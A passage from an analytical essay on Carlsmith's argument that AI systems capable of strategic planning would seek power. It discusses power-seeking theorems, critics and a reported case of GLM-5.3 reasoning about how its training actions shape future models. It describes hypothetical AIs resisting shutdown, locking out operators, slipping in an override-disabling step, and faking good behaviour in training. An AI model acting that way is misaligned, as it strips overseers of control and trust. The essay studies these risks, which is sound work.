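3. Making such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than making ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion.
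5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, which means that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the probability of such a catastrophe at about 5% in April 2021, and at more than 10% a year later. He defines a goal-directed system in the first claim, but the definition matters most for the third and fourth, where he has to explain why a system with the wrong objective would seek power.

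### Agentic planning and strategic awareness

A system with advanced capabilities outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. These capabilities determine how much harm it could do. The other two properties take the place of "goal-directed".

A system engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out. Carlsmith's standard examples are a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and a person working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then doing so. In each case, the person predicts what various actions would lead to and picks one whose outcome rates highly by some set of criteria. Carlsmith preferred the word "planning" to "trying" because people will readily say that a microwave is trying to warm their food, but not that it is planning to.

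A planner is strategically aware if it plans with a model good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. Roughly, it could predict the results of resisting shutdown about as accurately as a person could.

Carlsmith then listed things that he was not assuming about such a system:

- It need not contain an explicit objective function, which Hubinger and colleagues had required.
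- It need not maximize expected utility.
- Its objectives need not be simple, long-term or the same in all circumstances.
- It need not plan all the time, or have any objective between one task and the next.
- It need not be able to modify itself, or to do anything except answer questions.
- It may consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans.
- People need not have an easy way to tell whether it is planning.

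The remaining criterion is based on planning and has a tolerant standard of proof. People dispute whether humans really choose actions by modeling the outcomes. Carlsmith required only that humans do something close enough to justify predicting their behavior as if they did, at least sometimes, and he held AI systems to the same standard. The standard doesn't require a particular kind of algorithm. A table of maze moves large enough to behave exactly like a tree search would count as planning, because predicting its moves as if it planned would never give a wrong answer.

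He applied the definition to several systems:

| System | Does it plan? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games and Atari games | Yes | It learns a model of each game and uses it to choose moves |
| AlphaStar | Unclear | It carries out long, flexible strategies, but may not represent their long-term consequences |
| GPT-3 | Unclear | Its text does not reveal whether it planned while producing it |
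| A language model that only writes out a business plan on request | No | It does not write the plan as a way to promote its own objectives |
| Thermostat, forest fire or twitching robot | No | It does not use a model of the world to pursue the outcomes it causes |

None of these systems is clearly strategically aware. AlphaGo, which Carlsmith also counted as a planner, models only the Go board. He thought self-driving cars combine a crude route map with short-term predictions about traffic, which is not enough to work out the effects of having more computers.

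These verdicts are judgments rather than measurements. Work like Bush and colleagues' on Sokoban could now help settle a case like AlphaStar, but nobody has as clear an idea of what to look for in GPT-3 and its successors.

### From planning to power

Carlsmith calls behavior misaligned if the designers did not intend it and it results from a problem with the system's objectives, rather than from a lack of skill. His explanation of why misaligned planners would seek power has three premises and a conclusion:

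1. In some circumstance C, the system would be planning for a problematic objective.
2. Power would serve that objective in C.
3. The model that the system plans with puts it in a position to recognize this.
4. By default, then, people should expect it to seek power in C.

For the second premise, Carlsmith relied on a list of useful means that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had developed from Omohundro's. The list includes acquiring resources, staying in operation, keeping one's objectives from changing, improving one's own thinking and developing technology. Carlsmith also cited an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, but they learned to take control of blocks and ramps and lock them in place. This shows that resources can be useful for a goal that does not include them. It is weaker evidence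 for the third premise, because Carlsmith was unsure how much planning the agents did.

One objection is that many people plan well without much interest in power. Carlsmith replied that this has a lot to do with how much effort it takes to gain power. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check, even though they would not devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company.

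He admitted that this part of the argument was one of the places where his concepts were most likely to mislead. The inference works only if the planning and awareness are robust enough to support the prediction in step 4, and he had tried to define his terms so that such predictions would be valid. Weaker versions of the concepts might not justify the predictions, and a person could slip from one version to the other without noticing.

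For example, suppose "planning" means sometimes choosing actions by their predicted results. A coding agent then qualifies if it thinks through a list of edits before making them, so it is easy to argue that advanced AI will plan. But we learn little from this about whether the agent would plan in response to a threat to switch it off. Under a stricter definition, a system plans only if treating it as a planner also gives correct predictions in that situation. We could then safely infer that an agent that plans would plan in response to the threat, but we would have to know a good deal about its response before we could say that it plans. Carlsmith's first premise avoids some of this difficulty because it is about a particular circumstance. It still needs evidence about that circumstance, and planning elsewhere is only indirect evidence. Shah raised the same difficulty for anyone who infers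 a system's future behavior from how well a goal has explained its past behavior.

In a footnote to his report, Carlsmith sketches a version of the argument that doesn't refer to plans, objectives or models of the world. It starts with a system whose behavior brings about a certain type of outcome in a wide range of complex circumstances. If this behavior can be expected to generalize to a given circumstance, and power there would help to bring about that type of outcome, then the system will seek power there.

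As Carlsmith acknowledged, the argument depends mostly on the second step. The CoinRun agent reached the coin on many training levels, but the behavior that generalized was running to the right. The case is also weaker if training rewarded the outcome and penalized any power-seeking that the trainers could see. Carlsmith thought the argument was strongest when it relied on an expectation, stated or not, that something like agentic planning would develop. That seems right, because planning is a reason to expect a system to use means it never used in training.

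### Removing one criterion at a time

Carlsmith's example of misalignment without power-seeking is an AI that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but a problem with its objectives makes it supply only town A during certain storms. The blackouts could do a lot of harm without threatening humanity's future. The AI would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to calculate better ways of supplying town A, or if it resisted people who tried to take the grid away from it.

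The example can show which criteria the argument depends on. Suppose the AI meets all of them. During a storm, it is planning to keep town A supplied, and it knows that the operators are about to disconnect it so that they can supply both towns. Carlsmith's inference predicts that it will try to stop them. The table removes one property at a time and changes the others as little as possible.

| Property removed | The AI without it | Does the argument still predict resistance? |
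|---|---|---|
| Explicit objective | No single part of the network holds its preference for town A | Yes |
| Expected utility maximization | Its choices in other matters are inconsistent | Yes, if it keeps favoring town A during the storm |
| Search over many plans | It works backward from "town A has electricity" to one plan | Yes |
| Planning | A fixed rule sends all the electricity to town A in high winds | No |
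| Strategic awareness | It models power lines, but not the operators or itself | No, except by accident |
| Flexibility | It can't revise a plan once it has started | Yes, but a second attempt to disconnect it may succeed |
| Scale | It stops caring about town A when the storm ends | Yes, until the storm ends |
| Past behavior that a goal explains well | This is its first day in operation | Yes |

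Without planning, the AI wouldn't connect its own disconnection with town A losing electricity. Training could still have given it a second rule, to block the operators' commands in high winds, if blocking them had earned a reward. The AI would then resist disconnection without any planning, as in the footnoted version of the argument. But it would have had to do something similar during training, when people could have noticed.

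The accident in the row on strategic awareness could happen if the AI's model includes the command that disconnects it but not the people who send it. The AI might treat the command as something that cuts off town A, like a tree falling on a line, and block it just as it would route electricity around the tree. This crude resistance takes very little strategic awareness. The AI could not lie to the operators or predict what they would try next, though, because deception takes a lot more awareness.

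The result for scale fits Carlsmith's view of short-term objectives. An AI that cares about town A only until morning has a reason to lock the operators out tonight, but no reason to gather computers for next winter. He thought short-term objectives might well help with safety, though an extremely capable system could do great harm in a short time. He also expected people to want AI for long-term work such as running factories, and thought training on tasks with many steps would probably produce long-term objectives.

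The last row concerns evidence that the AI plans. A long record of rerouting electricity to town A around every obstacle would give an observer a better reason to think so, but the record does not cause the AI to resist. An AI that has just started work and is already planning for town A has the same reason to keep the operators out.

Carlsmith also describes two versions of the grid AI that have both planning and awareness, but for which the conclusion still fails. One plans strategically to supply town A but never considers plans that involve seeking power, perhaps because training reinforced habits of thought that steer away from them. The other considers such plans but rates them very low by its own standards. It might, for example, consider disobeying the operators worse than leaving town A in the dark. Carlsmith found the first version possible but thought it "a delicate dance" to train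 a system that understands power and would benefit from it, yet consistently overlooks it. None of the criteria rules out either version, because they describe how a system pursues a goal, while the conclusion also depends on what the goal is and which plans the system has learned to ignore.

### Planning without a single planner

The planning and awareness in this argument can be spread across several systems. Carlsmith imagines a company that replaces its chief executive with several programs. One predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings. Another generates plans that the first program predicts will earn a lot. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks for other programs. Together the programs plan, with strategic awareness, to raise the company's earnings, although no single program pursues that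 goal.

This makes Drexler's proposal to build AI as many separate services less reassuring. Someone could inspect each program and correctly conclude that none of them plans, yet the combination could still act to keep itself in charge. This would happen if the second program proposed a plan that made the combination harder to replace and the first predicted that the plan would raise earnings. The third program might reject the plan, and Carlsmith notes that people could do some of the work themselves as a check, but he expects pressure to hand over more of that work as the programs become faster.

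In *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training, Carlsmith distinguished "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. In a clean system, the ability to achieve goals is separate from the goal, so the same ability could serve a different goal. Xu had looked for this kind of separation. In a messy system, the two are tangled together in heuristics and habits, as they seem to be in people.

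The 2021 definition covers both clean and messy planners, but the inference to power-seeking is more reliable for clean ones, which can apply their full planning ability to any obstacle. A messy grid AI might plan expertly around broken power lines but respond to operators out of habit. It would meet the definition on most days but fail the first premise when the operators came to disconnect it. Messiness is only partly reassuring, since people are messy planners and some seek power very effectively.

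### What Ngo and Yudkowsky relied on

Carlsmith considered his analysis most similar to Ngo's in *AGI safety from first principles*. Ngo argued that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that the goals will conflict with human ones, and that the AIs will therefore gain control of humanity's future. The main difference is that Ngo needs large-scale goals for his second step, while Carlsmith left them out of his definition and discussed short-term objectives later, as a possible safeguard. This makes Carlsmith's first claim easier to satisfy, but he still has to explain why short-term objectives would not prevent the later claims from coming true.

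In a series of discussions with Ngo in 2021, Yudkowsky argued instead that the danger comes from the kind of thinking that very hard tasks require. To find a plan that works in the real world, a system has to search for actions that get past every obstacle, including people who might interfere. Ngo asked about an AI that only describes a plan that would achieve a goal and never carries it out. Yudkowsky thought this differed little from a dangerous system, because the search that produces the plan is the same.

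Carlsmith would not count such an AI as an agentic planner, because he excludes systems that generate plans without using them to promote objectives of their own. The grid example shows what remains of the argument. Suppose the operators ask the AI for the plan most likely to keep town A supplied, and step 14 of its answer disables their own override. If nobody notices and they carry out the plan, they lose control of the grid, even though the AI had no objective of keeping control itself. But they can read step 14 before carrying it out, which they could not do if the AI acted alone.

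Yudkowsky also doubted that training could produce great ability without this kind of thinking. Carlsmith quotes his suggestion that such thinking may be a default result of "optimizing anything hard enough", as when natural selection produced humans who can plan, although the process itself involves no planning. Ngo was less sure of this, and so was Carlsmith, who had the impression that people have often been wrong when they claimed that AI would need a certain ability for a task because humans use it.

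### Counting the goals that favor power

Some researchers have tried to prove that power is useful for most goals, whatever those goals are. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − d) / d) · E[V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the total reward the agent can collect from there if it acts optimally, with later rewards discounted by d. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as d approaches 1.

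In one example, an agent can shut down for good, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Each room has two positions. The agent can stay in either position in the right-hand room or move between them, but it can stay in only one position in the left-hand room. The reward for each position, and for being shut down, is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that shuts down gets the same reward forever, so its power is the average reward, 0.5. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in the better of the two positions, so its power is 0.67, the average of the larger of two random numbers. In the left-hand room, its power is 0.59 if d is 0.9 and it starts in the position where it can stay.

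In such environments, one action may lead to a set of options that includes a copy of everything a second action leads to, with only the names of the states changed. Turner and colleagues proved that in this case, for any reward function, at least as many ways of reassigning its rewards among the states make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. Shutdown usually leaves only one option, so in this sense most reward functions favor avoiding it.

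The theorem covers only agents that choose perfectly, which no trained system does. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed that requirement. In its main example, Pac-Man can die to a ghost or survive to reach an apple or a cherry. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. The ghost gets the 10 in two of them, so a Pac-Man that maximizes utility survives in the other four.

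This count also applies to decision procedures that don't maximize, as long as they are retargetable. A procedure is called retargetable if, for every setting that leads to the ghost, swapping some of its parameters produces a setting that leads to a fruit. If n different swaps work, and never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings favor a fruit as favor the ghost. For the Pac-Man above, n is 2. A procedure that always chooses the ghost is not retargetable, but one that picks among the three outcomes at random is, and with it Pac-Man survives two times out of three.

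The random procedure meets none of the criteria for goal-directedness, since it doesn't plan or predict anything. It "seeks power" only in the sense that it tends to end up where more options are open. Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the process that trains a system. They speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, and may eventually produce systems that take power from people. Their theorem removes the requirement that choices be optimal, but it would take a further argument to get from Pac-Man's options to power over people.

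### Thorstad's criticism

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Power would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

The argument for catastrophe needs the third. Thorstad, a philosopher, has many goals that money would serve, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. This is compatible with Carlsmith's example of the billion-dollar check, since taking the check harms nothing the person cares about. The argument therefore depends on whether an AI would have other objectives that count strongly enough against taking power.

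Thorstad first objects that the theorems do not establish that agents would disempower humanity. In Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent gains power by putting itself in a better position to save the whales. An agent could also avoid shutdown without disempowering humanity. Thorstad cites another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, who argues that getting rid of humans might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

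Thorstad's second complaint is that a designer could easily reverse the result. The designer could replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it can only count sheep. He calls this network Dreamland. If it is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. The same change works in the Pac-Man example. If there were three kinds of death and still two fruits, a death would have the highest of five different utilities in 3/5 of the possible assignments.

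A defender could say that a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply but points out that accepting it means abandoning the method of counting that made shutdown look unlikely. Ngo found a similar difficulty in coherence arguments, where the verdict depends on which differences between outcomes matter. The theorems don't specify which differences matter, so someone has to decide that before counting anything.

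The third complaint is that an agent acts on the values it has, so the number of rearrangements of those values that would favor something else is irrelevant. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make that person a robber. Adding blackmail and murder as options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favor a crime, but it does not make the person any more likely to commit one. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, had made a similar point about designers, who use some judgment when they pick reward functions.

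These objections succeed if the theorems are treated as predictions. A count of reward functions becomes a probability only with an account of how training leads to one set of values instead of another. Turner and Tadepalli note that a trained agent may not pursue the reward function it was trained on. Turner and colleagues also point out a related weakness in the definition of power. If the only reward function considered rewards being shut down, then shutdown is the state with the most power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, analyzed the power-seeking claim in a more abstract framework and concluded that it contains an element of truth but might be of limited use for prediction.

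Thorstad is less convincing about the values that real systems will have. He doubts that an advanced AI would misunderstand its instructions badly enough to cause a disaster. He told GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everybody tumors to speed up its research. It refused and explained why this would be wrong. But Carlsmith had argued in 2021 that a capable system would probably understand the objectives people want it to pursue, and that the main difficulty would be getting it to pursue them. GPT-4o's answer is evidence that it understands such objectives, but much weaker evidence of how it would act if it controlled a laboratory.

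These objections weaken Carlsmith's inference less than they weaken the theorems, because the inference concerns a system that already has a problematic objective and can see that power would serve it. Thorstad's bank robbery example still applies, since a system can have one bad objective and others that stop it from acting on that one. This is the second of Carlsmith's two exceptions, and nobody knows how often training would produce such a system.

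### Strategic awareness in current models

Language models have learned a lot about power from their training text, so the first part of strategic awareness, a good enough model of the world, is no longer difficult to achieve. Finding out whether they use this knowledge when they plan is harder.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) compares strategic awareness with a related property, situational awareness, which means knowing that one is an AI and whether one is in training or in use. Tests like the Situational Awareness Dataset mostly measure situational awareness. A system could pass them without knowing what it would gain from more computers, and another could make excellent plans to acquire computers without ever having considered whether it is in training.

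Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, made the most relevant recent observation. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts of routine tests in which the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect later models. For example, it considered that a misaligned action might be reinforced and so become more likely, and it took this into account in deciding what to do. The researchers had not tried to provoke this reasoning, and the tests in which it appeared did not mention training or future models.

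This is better evidence than a quiz answer, because the model brought up the consequences itself while working on something else. It also bears directly on the third premise of Carlsmith's inference. Bostrom lists keeping one's objectives from changing as one of the means, and GLM-5.3 seems able to recognize that its behavior in training can affect a later model's dispositions. Højmark and Newman point out that a misaligned model would need this ability in order to behave well in training, keep its goals, and pursue them afterward.

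The observation is far from enough to show that GLM-5.3 seeks power. The model appeared to protect goals that it seemed to think its developers wanted, and it was reasoning about training, not about acquiring resources or resisting people. It is also unclear whether a long-term aim lay behind the reasoning. The researchers' best guess is that it grew out of a habit, developed during reinforcement learning, of reasoning elaborately about how tests work and what they reward. A model could pick up that habit because it earned rewards, without caring what happens to its successors.

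Such reasoning can also be mistaken, whereas Carlsmith's definition requires a reasonably accurate model of the world. OpenAI describes how an AI model might correctly infer that it is in an alignment test, where it should refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. In some scenarios, after reinforcement learning to improve capabilities, this reasoning became so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in a test.

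Even accurate knowledge may have little effect when an agent acts. A LessWrong post, *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, distinguishes between being able to explain an action's consequences and letting that knowledge limit what one does. An agent might know how a company responds to a security breach but give this little weight after a long effort to get past some obstacle. At that moment it is not strategically aware in Carlsmith's sense, because its plan doesn't use its knowledge of how people will react. It is then less likely to take precautions against being shut down, but it may be just as likely to break in.
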